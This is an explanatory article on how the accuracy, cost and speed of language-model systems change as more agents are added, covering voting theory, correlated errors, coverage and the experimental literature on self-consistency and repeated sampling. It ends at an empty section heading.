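# How task performance changes as more language-model agents work together

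## What adding agents means and how its effect is measured

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, choosing an action such as a web search or a file edit and reading the result before choosing the next. Because an agent is software, anyone who can pay for the computing can run many copies at once, and researchers and companies have put anything from a handful to a thousand of them on a single task. Extra agents can make a result more reliable or produce it sooner, but they can also cost more without improving the answer. How much each additional agent contributes matters to people who build with agents and to those forecasting what large groups of AI agents could do in research.

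### Agents, tokens and context windows

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. OpenAI estimates that an English token is roughly four characters, or three quarters of a word. Anthropic estimates about 3.5 characters for its Claude models. Many models also write hidden reasoning tokens before they answer. Providers charge by the token, so token counts are the usual measure of effort and cost.

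The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, including the response it is writing. Anthropic likens it to working memory. Current flagship Claude models hold up to a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick* according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. Agents fill the window quickly because every page they open goes into it, and every new step sends the whole window through the model again. An agent that takes 20 steps and adds 1,000 tokens at each accumulates 20,000 tokens but makes the model process 210,000. Two agents taking ten steps each would make it process 110,000, so a team does not always process more tokens than a single agent. When the window is nearly full, the software can have the model summarise the conversation and continue from the summary. Summaries and written notes let one agent run for a very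 long time, though it loses any details the summaries leave out.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a single agent from a team by where the reasoning happens. A single agent is one sequential loop controlled by one model instance, even if it uses tools or criticises its own drafts. A team has several instances, each with its own memory, that exchange messages or hand in results. Usage is looser in practice. Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, in Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, reserve "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process, but Kim and colleagues point out that many "multi-agent" studies use quiz-like tasks that need no interaction with an environment.

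### Five forms of team

Suppose a school wants 500 copies of a booklet and needs to know which of three print shops is cheapest, including delivery. Each shop lists its own prices and discounts online. A single agent visits the three sites in turn, calculates each total and names a shop.

In the simplest team, each agent attempts the whole task independently. Suppose five agents each look for the cheapest shop without seeing one another's work. If three name shop B, one names A and one names C, majority voting returns B, the most common answer. But if all five misread the same discount, voting won't correct the mistake. Effective team size, which can be calculated with formulas from probability theory, accounts for such shared mistakes. It is the number of fully independent agents that would provide as much information as the actual team, so five agents that always make the same mistakes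 have an effective size of one.

In multi-agent debate, the agents see one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. The agent that chose shop A reads that shop B delivers free above 400 copies, and switches. An agent could also switch from a right answer to a wrong one. Kim and colleagues count *d* × *n* × *k* model calls for *n* agents taking *k* steps in each of *d* rounds, so four agents taking five steps in each of three rounds need 60 calls, while a single agent taking five steps needs five.

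An orchestrator is an agent that splits the task, hands parts to other agents and combines their results. Here it starts three subagents, each with a separate conversation, and gives each one a shop. The subagents read the long price lists and each return one figure, so the lists don't fill the orchestrator's context window. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a product that works this way, with a lead agent and several subagents searching in parallel. The orchestrator is also a bottleneck. If the subagent on shop A discovers a discount code that works at shop C, that information has to pass through the orchestrator, which may not recognize its importance. Some systems also let the workers communicate directly. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, documentation for the company's coding tool, describes teams that have a lead but whose workers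 also message each other and claim jobs from a shared list. Each job stays locked until the jobs it depends on are complete.

With fixed roles, a designer divides the work beforehand, so that one agent collects prices, another calculates, and a third looks for errors. The smallest version has a generator that produces work and a verifier that accepts it or sends it back with comments. Each handoff can lose context. For example, the agent collecting prices may pass on a quote without noting that it was unclear whether the quote included tax.

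In an open community, no agent is in charge. Agents read from and write to a shared store, and each decides what to do next. For example, one posts shop A's price, another corrects it for tax, and a third adds a shop that the school never mentioned. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) lists the typical problems: duplicated work, contradictory approaches, and loops in which two agents keep responding to each other's posts and use tokens without making progress. Someone has to write a stopping rule to end such loops.

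These forms differ in their communication topology, the pattern of which agents can send messages to which others. An orchestrator with *n* subagents needs *n* two-way links. If all *n* agents can message each other, they need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, which is 45 for ten agents and 4,950 for a hundred. Coordination overhead is the extra tokens, time and errors that come from dividing work and exchanging messages. The topology strongly affects how fast this overhead grows.

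### Three yardsticks for a gain

Measuring the gain from adding agents requires a single-agent baseline, the result of one agent working alone on the same task. That agent's work is usually limited in one of three ways. Under equal total computation, it may use as much computation as the whole team. Under equal elapsed time, it stops when the team stops. Under equal effort per agent, it gets the allowance of one team member, so a team of four uses four times as much.

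An invented example shows how much the choice matters. An orchestrator and three subagents have 10,000 tokens each, and every agent uses 2,000 tokens a minute. The orchestrator plans for two and a half minutes, the subagents work in parallel for five, and the orchestrator then combines their findings for another two and a half. The team uses 40,000 tokens in ten minutes and is right 65% of the time on such tasks. A single agent does better the longer it works.

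| Yardstick | Lone agent's allowance | Lone agent right | Team right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal effort per agent | 10,000 tokens (5 minutes) | 50% | 65% |
| Equal elapsed time | 20,000 tokens (10 minutes) | 60% | 65% |
| Equal total cost | 40,000 tokens (20 minutes) | 75% | 65% |

The same team of agents can win clearly, win narrowly or lose, depending on the measure. Each result can be valid because users have different priorities. A firm fixing an outage cares about how long the work takes, while one processing a million invoices cares about the total cost.

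Time and cost can change by different amounts because they add up differently. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026) treats a team's run as a graph of steps, some of which need the output of others. Cost is the sum over all steps. Elapsed time is the length of the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must wait for one another, so speeding up a step off that path saves no time. A parallel phase lasts as long as its slowest agent, so it tends to take longer with more agents. *Latency and Cost of Multi-Agent Intelligent Tutoring at Scale* (2026) compares this to rolling three dice and keeping the highest, which averages 4.96, compared with 3.5 for a single die. With ten dice the average is 5.82.

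Reported speed-ups therefore need careful interpretation. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models act as orchestrators, divides the summed duration of all model and tool calls by the elapsed time. The invented team would score 2, since its calls add up to 20 minutes and it finished in ten. Going by the table, however, a lone agent would need more than ten minutes but less than 20 to reach the same 65%. The ratio compares the team with its own work done in sequence, some of which a lone agent might never have done. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) warns that teams often take longer overall than one agent, because the total computation grows so much.

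### Splitting a budget and adding to it

Experiments can add agents in two ways. In the first, the total budget is fixed, so each added agent reduces every agent's share. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) uses this design. Its single agent gets the entire budget *B* for one line of reasoning, while each worker in a chain of *k* gets *B*/*k*, and two debaters or four agents in fixed roles divide *B* evenly. In the second, each agent has its own budget, so a team of ten uses ten times as much as one agent.

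A fixed-budget experiment isolates the effect of how agents are organised. It cannot show what happens when someone buys more computing to run more agents, which is the case forecasters care about. They usually describe this case with the parallelization exponent λ, under which *N* copies of an AI researcher count as *N* to the power λ units of research labour. At λ = 1 every copy counts in full, and at λ = 0.5 a hundred copies do the work of ten. Each copy in that formula adds to the total effort, so a team that does worse than a single agent under a fixed budget does not by itself imply a low λ.

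"Equal budget" has several meanings. Tran and Kiela count only the tokens of intermediate reasoning and leave out prompts and final answers, so the tokens agents read in messages are not counted. Kim and colleagues, in their study of 260 configurations, match the total number of reasoning rounds. Neither method guarantees equal cost in dollars. The budget is also only a maximum, so a single agent may stop well short of it while a team, which makes several calls, uses more.

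### What else can produce a gain

The most common confound is that teams use more computation than a single agent. Anthropic reports that in its testing teams typically use three to ten times as many tokens as one agent on equivalent tasks, because they duplicate context, exchange messages and summarise results for one another. A single agent might have done as well with the same number of tokens. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, complain that published comparisons rarely control for the number of model calls, total cost, retries or sampled answers.

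Prompts are harder to equalise, because a team's designers spend weeks on its instructions but may write only a paragraph for the single-agent baseline. Anthropic has seen developers spend months building elaborate teams, then get equivalent results by improving a single agent's prompt. Newer models also make comparisons unfair, especially in reports from large projects, which may compare a team using this year's model with a single agent using last year's. Any gain then combines the effect of the team with the effect of the newer model.

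A weak baseline is a single agent that answers once, perhaps without the tools the team has. Jwalapuram and colleagues use a stronger baseline, which samples five answers from one model and takes the majority. This is nearly the same as the first form of team described above. Tran and Kiela class independent attempts with a judge as a multi-agent system, while the "independent" team of Kim and colleagues joins its members' outputs together without a vote. Two studies can therefore agree on every number and still disagree about whether the "multi-agent" system performed better, so it helps to check what the agents did in each study.

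### Which tasks divide, and which results one can check

The booklet task is decomposable, because nobody needs shop A's price to look up shop B's. Other tasks are sequential, with each step depending on the one before. Kim and colleagues give an example from the game Minecraft, where an agent has to craft a wall. A lone agent looks up the recipe, moves the blocks into place and crafts. A team assigns one member to the recipe, another to the inventory and a third to the crafting, but only the third does anything necessary, since the lookup is instant and everyone can see the inventory. Their contrasting example is financial analysis, where a lone agent goes through merger news and company filings one after another and runs out of steps before covering enough, while a team can go through the sources at the same time.

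Real tasks usually combine parts that can be done independently with parts that depend on each other, so performance depends heavily on how the work is divided among agents. Anthropic recommends dividing it by the context each part needs. For example, separate agents can research market trends in Asia and in Europe, or build two software components with an agreed interface. The same agent should plan, write and test a single feature, because testing it requires knowing why certain choices were made when writing it.

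Tran and Kiela describe mathematically how a team can lose information when a task is divided badly. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything in a lone agent's context, and *M* the messages that a team derives from *C*. Then *I*(*Y*;*C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*;*M*), where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. This holds because an agent with the full context could write the same messages itself and draw the same conclusion from them. The result assumes that the lone agent uses its context perfectly. Real models do worse when the context is long or full of irrelevant material, and Tran and Kiela acknowledge that a team working from short extracts may do better in those cases. The inequality also covers only messages derived from *C*, so it doesn't apply when subagents each read different websites and bring in material the lone agent never had.

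Whether the result can be checked matters just as much. A verifier is anything that can tell a right result from a wrong one, such as a test suite for code or a program that checks mathematical proofs. With a reliable verifier, one success in a hundred attempts is enough, and the relevant measure is coverage, the share of problems that at least one of several attempts solves. Without a reliable verifier, the right attempt has to be picked out some other way. A vote can do this if most agents are right and their answers can match, as the name of a print shop can. No two research reports match, so Anthropic had a language model grade its research system's output against a list of criteria.

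Many tasks can be checked only in part. Automated tests catch code that fails, but Schluntz and Zhang still want human review to see whether the code suits the wider system. According to Anthropic, a verifier agent told only to judge whether the work is good will approve nearly anything. For some creative work, judging an approach may be as hard as producing one. In such cases, a larger team can produce more good answers without getting better at identifying them.

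## What probability theory predicts about pooled answers

When every agent attempts the whole task alone, probability theory can predict how much a larger team helps. The predictions depend on how often a single attempt is right and how often the attempts fail together.

### Independent voters

The French mathematician Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. It applies to a group that chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of which is right. It assumes that the number of voters is odd, so there are no ties, and that each voter independently picks the right answer with the same probability *p*. As the group grows, its accuracy rises toward 100% if *p* is above one half and falls toward zero if *p* is below one half.

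Take three voters who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%, because any one of the three could be the one who errs. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. For *n* voters, the same calculation adds up every outcome in which more than half are right:

P(majority right) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), for all *k* > *n*/2

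Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters from *n*.

| Voters | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 24.7% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 2.1% |

*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Shteingart, Marom and colleagues, 2020) proves the theorem by adding two voters at a time. The new voters can change the result only if the existing vote was decided by a margin of one, and then only if both are right when the majority was wrong, or both are wrong when it was right. If each voter is right with probability *p*, adding two voters to a group of *n* = 2*m* + 1 changes its accuracy by C(*n*, *m*) [*p*(1 − *p*)]^(*m* + 1) (2*p* − 1). The last factor makes the change a gain when *p* is above 50% and a loss when it is below, and the rest shrinks as the group grows. At *p* = 60%, going from one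 voter to three adds 4.8 percentage points, from three to five adds 3.5, and from 99 to 101 adds 0.1.

Voting needs many more votes when a model's two most common answers are almost equally likely. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) roughly estimates that 4/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)² votes are enough to identify the most common answer with 95% confidence, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities of the two answers. That is 100 votes for a 60–40 split and 10,000 for a 51–49 split.

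With three or more possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that a large vote returns the most likely answer, because each answer's share settles at its probability as votes accumulate. The distribution of wrong answers therefore matters too. Suppose 40% of attempts at the booklet task name the right print shop. A very large vote will almost always be wrong if the other 60% all name the same wrong shop, but almost always right if they split evenly between two wrong shops. Even with only three votes, formulas in Liu (2026), *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, give a 35.2% chance of a right answer when the errors are concentrated and 42.4% when they are spread out.

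### Voters who share mistakes

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which violates Condorcet's assumption of independence. Survey statisticians have a similar problem, since ten people from one household give a pollster less information than ten strangers do. Their standard correction is the Kish design effect, which *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) applies to teams of agents.

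Score each agent 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average score of *N* independent agents has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. If every pair of agents has correlation ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (*N* − 1)ρ, which is the design effect. Setting this variance equal to that of a smaller, fully independent team gives the effective team size:

effective size = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

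With ρ = 0.2, ten agents are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 4.8. Adding more agents never raises the effective size above 1/ρ, which is 5.

The formula assumes that all pairs are equally correlated, which may not hold in a team that mixes different models. The ceiling also requires ρ to stay the same as the team grows, an assumption that Bertalanič and Fortuna relax with a two-parameter law. And the formula matches the variance of an average, which does not determine the accuracy of a vote. For example, a team might consist of agents that are each right 60% of the time. On one task in five, they all copy their answer from the same web page, which is also right 60% of the time, and on the other tasks they work independently. Their correlation is 0.2, so their effective size cannot exceed five, and five independent voters would be right 68% of the time.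 But a very large team of these agents would be right on nearly all the independent tasks and on 60% of the copied ones, or 92% overall. Effective size measures redundancy, and using it to predict accuracy requires further assumptions about how the agents share errors.

The correlation between attempts also depends on whether it is measured on a single question or across many. Suppose two models each score 60% on a benchmark of two-answer questions. The first has a 60% chance of being right on every question, so voting over many attempts brings its score close to 100%. The second is always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, so voting leaves its score at 60%. If each attempt starts afresh, attempts at any one question are independent for both models. Across the whole benchmark, the second model's attempts are perfectly correlated, because one right answer to a question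 guarantees that all its other answers to that question are right too. If *q* is a model's chance of being right on a question and *m* is the average of *q*, the correlation across questions is the variance of *q* divided by *m*(1 − *m*).

This distinction resolves an apparent contradiction in the work of Bertalanič and Fortuna. They write that independent sampling has ρ = 0 by construction, yet on 724 difficult multiple-choice questions they measure agreement of about 0.97 (1 is full agreement) between copies of a small Qwen model that have not yet communicated. Zero is correct for repeated attempts at one fixed question. The 0.97 reflects how often two copies choose the same option across the whole set, and it will be high whenever the model strongly favours one option on most questions, whether or not that option is right.

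### One success among many attempts

Coverage follows a simpler formula. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *N* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so

coverage = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With *p* = 5%, coverage is 40% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. Coverage never falls as attempts are added, although voting accuracy can. Coverage also depends on how success varies between problems. A model that always solves 5% of the problems and never solves the others has a coverage of 5%, however many attempts it makes.

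Only a verifier can turn coverage into correct results. A hundred attempts at *p* = 5% produce about five right answers and 95 wrong ones, and a user who picks one at random is right only 5% of the time. A majority vote over many attempts does even worse if one wrong answer comes up more often than the right one. This is why, in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, majority voting levelled off quickly while coverage kept improving.

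The verifier's own mistakes also limit the gain. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also accepts 10% of the wrong ones. From a hundred attempts, it will accept about five right answers and 9.5 wrong ones, so only 34% of accepted answers are right. Adding more agents produces more accepted answers but doesn't change the share that are right. Reducing the false acceptance rate to 1% raises that share to 84%.

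### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

Most benchmarks contain some questions that a model usually gets right and others that it usually gets wrong. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?*, worked out how voting affects the average. In their model, every question has two possible answers. A share α of the questions are easy, meaning that each vote is right with probability *p*₁ above one half. The rest are hard, with a probability *p*₂ below one half. Going from *K* votes to *K* + 2, where *K* is odd and *M* = (*K* + 1)/2, changes accuracy in proportion to

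α(2*p*₁ − 1)[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)]^*M* − (1 − α)(1 − 2*p*₂)[*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]^*M*

The part before the minus sign is the gain on easy questions, and the part after it is the loss on hard ones. Votes settle fastest on questions whose probability is far from one half. When *p*₁ + *p*₂ > 1, the easy questions are further from one half than the hard ones, so the gains run out while the losses continue. Accuracy then rises and later falls, as long as the first step is a gain. That requires

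α > 1 − 1/*t*, where *t* = 1 + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)(½ − *p*₂) / [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)(*p*₁ − ½)]

If α is at or below this threshold, accuracy keeps falling as votes are added. When *p*₁ + *p*₂ < 1, accuracy keeps rising if α is at or above the threshold, and otherwise falls before it rises. The paper's printed theorem gives different conditions, apparently by mistake. The conditions here follow from the paper's formula for the change in accuracy and fit its simulations. For example, with α = 0.6, *p*₁ = 0.85 and *p*₂ = 0.4, the printed theorem implies that accuracy rises forever, but in the simulation it peaked at five votes.

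In an example from Liu, a model has a 90% chance on 70% of the questions and a 40% chance on the other 30%. The threshold for α is 0.4, so accuracy should rise and then fall. It is 75% with one vote, 78.6% with three, 78.9% with five and 78.5% with seven. With 23 votes it drops below the accuracy of a single vote, and it eventually approaches 70%. Liu constructs four other sets of questions on which one vote is also right 75% of the time:

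| Chance of a right vote on each question | Effect of more votes | Eventual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% on 3/4 of questions, 0% on 1/4 | No change | 75% |
| 100% on 2/3, 25% on 1/3 | Falls quickly | 66.7% |
| 100% on 7/12, 60% on 5/24, 20% on 5/24 | Falls, then rises | 79.2% |
| 90% on 7/10, 40% on 3/10 | Rises, then falls | 70% |
| 100% on 24/49, 51% on 25/49 | Rises very slowly | 100% |

A single accuracy score therefore cannot predict whether voting will help. Measuring accuracy at a few team sizes is not enough either. Liu proves that no finite set of such measurements determines the accuracy voting approaches as the team grows without further assumptions about the questions, so a gain in small teams may reverse in larger ones.

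Chen and colleagues checked their account on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They collected 400 answers to each question in four multiple-choice sets, drew votes at random from those answers, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. In the conference version, *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, accuracy on a set of high-school physics questions rose and then fell as votes were added. More votes raised accuracy on 53% of the questions and lowered it on the other 47%. Accuracy also rose and then fell on 500 fact-checking questions. On one of these, the model gave the right answer 34% of the time and a particular wrong answer 56% of the time, so a large vote was almost certain to pick the wrong one.

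Chen and colleagues define an easy question as one that a very large vote gets right, so accuracy on easy questions has to end up at 100%. This makes the split into easy and hard questions weaker evidence than it looks. The finding that real benchmarks contained enough hard questions to pull the average down is more informative. Chen and colleagues also correctly predicted the best number of votes in all 15 simulated cases, but the simulation shared the theory's assumptions, so it mainly confirms the algebra. Different questions will be hard for newer models, and their accuracy curves may peak at a different number of votes or not at all.

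Chen and colleagues also tried a simple verifier, in which the model reviewed each of its answers and discarded those it judged wrong before the vote. This did not reliably remove the problem. With the verifier, accuracy on the physics questions fell before it rose. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the best result with the verifier was lower than the best from plain voting.

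### What the formulas leave out

These formulas treat each agent as one more attempt at the whole task. They do not cover division of labour, which can give very different results. Suppose a program needs ten components and an agent gets each one right half the time. A complete attempt works once in 1,024 tries on average, so agents who always start from scratch will write about 10,000 components before one program works. If tests can check each component separately, the agents need to redo only the failures and will write about 20 components. This works only if the tests are reliable and the finished components fit together.

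When agents exchange messages, copied mistakes raise ρ, and facts learned from other agents raise *p*. Shared work products have similar, lasting effects. A useful lemma or working module improves every later agent's chance of success, while an undetected bug reduces it.

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, prove a limit that holds even when agents exchange messages. The agents' transcript cannot provide more information about the right answer than the uncertainty that remains once the question is known. This limit is hard to apply to reasoning, because a well-posed mathematics problem already determines its answer. By this measure no uncertainty remains, even if finding the answer takes years. Information theory doesn't measure the work of computing an answer, which may be most of what additional agents contribute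 on long tasks.

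## Experiments on repeated sampling and voting

Many experiments test the simplest kind of team, in which each agent attempts the whole task alone. They measure the benefit of extra attempts but not of cooperation. In most of them, an "agent" is a single answer from a model without tools.

### Votes among up to 40 answers

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard procedure, self-consistency. The prompt contains a few worked examples, so the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The model answers the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of words so that its reasoning varies. A program then extracts the answer from each attempt and returns the most common one.

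Wang and colleagues drew 40 answers per question from each of four models. For comparison, they had each model reason through the question once without randomness. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. UL2, a much weaker model, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%. UL2's results on two other sets of mathematics problems show how the gain grew with the number of answers:

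| Answers per question | AQuA | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.7% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 24.9% | 11.3% |
| 10 | 25.3% | 12.3% |
| 40 | 26.9% | 15.0% |

Five answers gave almost three quarters of the gain from voting on AQuA, but ten gave only half of the gain on MultiArith. Wang and colleagues concluded that accuracy usually levels off quickly and recommended starting with five or ten answers. Part of the gain only makes up for accuracy lost to the random sampling that voting requires, since UL2 scored 23.6% on AQuA with one answer and no randomness.

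Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *More Agents Is All You Need*, used nearly the same procedure and called each answer an agent. Two programs rarely match word for word, so for coding tasks they returned the program whose text was most similar to all the others. Accuracy rose for every model on every task when they went from one agent to 40:

| Task | Llama2-13B | Llama2-70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
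| GSM8K | 35% → 59% | 54% → 74% | 73% → 85% |
| MATH (harder mathematics problems) | 3% → 9% | 5% → 11% | 29% → 39% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 42% → 51% | 55% → 60% | 59% → 70% |
| Tracking chess positions | 14% → 18% | 12% → 13% | 51% → 55% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 14% → 18% | 24% → 33% | 67% → 73% |

On GSM8K, 15 copies of Llama2-13B did about as well as one copy of the larger Llama2-70B. GPT-3.5 used about 235 tokens per GSM8K answer, so 40 agents used about 9,400. Li and colleagues did not give a single agent that many tokens to reason with, so their results don't show that 40 short attempts beat one long one.

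"More Agents Is All You Need" reports larger gains on harder tasks, but this depends on whether gains are measured relative to the original score or in percentage points. Llama2-13B tripled its score on MATH, from 3% to 9%, while it gained 24 points on the easier GSM8K. A clearer test was an artificial task in which GPT-3.5 had to add up products of random whole numbers and say which of several equally likely ranges contained the total. As the numbers grew, the gain from 40 votes first increased and then shrank, probably because the model was too rarely right on the hardest versions. Longer sums increased the gain, because errors accumulate from step to step and voting can remove some of them. Voting on each step separately helped more than voting only on the final answer. Splitting the choice in two also helped, raising accuracy from 21% to 31% when the model first narrowed the total down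 to one of eight wide ranges and then chose among 32 narrow ones.

Newer work also finds small returns beyond about ten voters. *EMS* (2026) tests a voting method that saves model calls by stopping early. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, increasing the pool from nine to 13 agents used 29.9% more tokens and improved accuracy by 1.52%.

### Thousands of attempts at one problem

Coverage keeps growing for much longer. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem. The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports and feature requests from software projects, each attempt was a full agent run with tools for reading and editing code. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% of these tasks with one attempt and 56%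 with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt.

Brown and colleagues found that an exponentiated power law describes most of their curves:

coverage ≈ exp(*a* *k*^*b*)

Here *k* is the number of attempts, and *a* and *b* are fitted to the data. Both are negative when coverage rises towards 100%. For example, a curve through the two SWE-bench figures has *a* = −1.84 and *b* = −0.21. It gives 27% for five attempts, close to the 29.6% that Brown and colleagues measured. Extended to 2,500 attempts, it gives 70%, so ten times as many attempts would add 14 percentage points. The fit is worse on some tasks, notably formal mathematics, and more attempts don't always help. The Pythia models, which had seen little code in training, generated no correct solutions to the programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

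Repeated attempts with a weaker model can also solve more problems for less money than one attempt with a stronger model. Five attempts at each SWE-bench Lite problem with DeepSeek's model cost $10.80 in total and solved 29.6% of the problems, while one attempt at each with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and solved 26.7%. This comparison counts a problem as solved if any attempt passes the benchmark's tests, but a programmer fixing a new bug may not have such tests. Brown and colleagues also found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same code. In the programming contest set, correct solutions failed the tests on 35 of 122 problems.

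### The selection bottleneck

Without such tests, most of the extra coverage does not lead to correct final answers. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing among Llama-3-8B's answers to MATH problems: a majority vote, the top score from a reward model (a model trained to rate answers), and a vote weighted by those scores. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the largest improvement in accuracy from any method was from 40.5% to 41.4%. All three methods levelled off at around 100 attempts, although the model was still producing correct answers to problems it had not solved before.

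Some of those right answers might have been lucky guesses, which a careful verifier should reject. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 right answers to GSM8K problems and found more than 90% of it sound. Most of the reasoning was sound even on problems that the model rarely solved, so a better verifier could have used it to recognize right answers. They did not repeat the check on MATH, where luck may matter more. Coverage there rose from 0.27% to 57% for Pythia-160M, a tiny model.

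The bottleneck remains in newer models. *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) reports an average gap of 14.4 percentage points between the accuracy of one attempt and the coverage of 32 attempts, across six models and four mathematics benchmarks. The gap was smallest for strong models already close to a perfect score. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) finds a significant gap even for frontier models on agentic tasks. When a model judged its own candidates, the accuracy of its choices fell further behind coverage as the number of candidates grew. A new ranking method, SCORPIO, improved selection but still left a gap at large budgets. Judging also uses computation that could have gone to more attempts. In a review of earlier studies, *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) notes that not all comparisons count this computation.

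### Voting by models that reason

Current models often reason at length before they answer, which changes how their mistakes are distributed. Althoubi (2026) studied this in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, using two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. Each model answered every question eight times. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to be identical with reasoning on. For the larger model on 500 MATH problems, the probability rose from 30% to 49%.

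This should make voting less useful, since identical errors can outvote the right answer. But reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which the models were right less than half the time, from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Across eight models on the MATH problems, going from one answer to eight removed about a quarter of the errors, with or without reasoning. The reasoning models were already right about 95% of the time, so their accuracy rose by only 1.1 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the others.

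Althoubi also tried to improve the vote by giving more weight to answers in which the model appeared more confident, based on signals such as the length of its reasoning or the probability it assigned to its answer. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark significantly beat a plain majority vote after a correction for the number of tests.

Voting can raise a model's average accuracy even when it makes a right answer less likely on most questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on 198 hard science questions from GPQA. Voting raised the Qwen model's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered its chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions. The Llama model's average rose from 27.3% to 31.3%, while its chance of a right answer fell on 65.7% of the questions. Large gains on a minority of questions outweighed the losses on the rest.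 Chen and colleagues described this mixture of easy and hard questions in theory. A user who cares about one particular hard question may therefore be better off without the vote.

### Agreement without verification

Wang and colleagues found that agreement among a model's answers was highly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested using it to estimate confidence. That works less well on hard questions. Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers, 50 per question, in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*. On GPQA, GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time when more than 80% of its answers agreed. Part of the agreement came from the position of the options, since shuffling them cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%. The 48% figure is rough because students ran the experiments separately and did not record the exact model versions. A smaller check on Claude models, including Opus 4.7,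 also found overconfidence.

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (*Consensus is Not Verification*, 2026) tested whether voting makes answers more truthful when there is no way to check them. They asked five open models 335 yes-or-no questions, 25 times each, covering general facts, common sense, expert knowledge and events after the models' training. They tried a majority vote, two rules based on the models' stated confidence, and two based on the models' predictions of how others would vote. No rule consistently beat a single answer, even when all five models voted together. A majority vote changed the models' accuracy by between −0.1 and +5.9 percentage points on the 100 factual questions, and by between −3.1 and +1.6 points on the 35 expert questions. These question sets are too small to rule out a moderate gain.

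One experiment shows that models can agree because of a shared habit, without any shared knowledge. Models received random 32-character strings and had to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, yet the choices of some pairs of models had a correlation as high as 0.35.

The format of the answers seems to explain the success of voting in mathematics better than the explanation Denisov-Blanch and colleagues give, which is that verifiers are available there to filter out wrong answers. Self-consistency improved PaLM's score by 18 points without a verifier. Wrong numerical answers can differ from one another, whereas all the mistaken votes on a yes-or-no question go to the same option. Bertalanič and Fortuna's fitted curves imply that 30 separate answers from a small Qwen model were as varied as 4.7 independent ones on arithmetic problems, but only 1.1 on difficult multiple-choice questions.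 Prompts that asked for just "yes" or "no" may also have limited the benefit of voting, because they did little to encourage different lines of reasoning. The findings are strong evidence against treating agreement as proof, but weaker evidence that voting fails on every question without a verifier.

Votes from different models give mixed results. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), agreement with other models identified the right candidate more often than self-consistency did on all seven benchmarks, by 0.5 to 20 percentage points. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the difficulty was again in selecting the right answer. With 15 models, though,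 some of those right answers were probably guesses.

### Voting on an agent's actions

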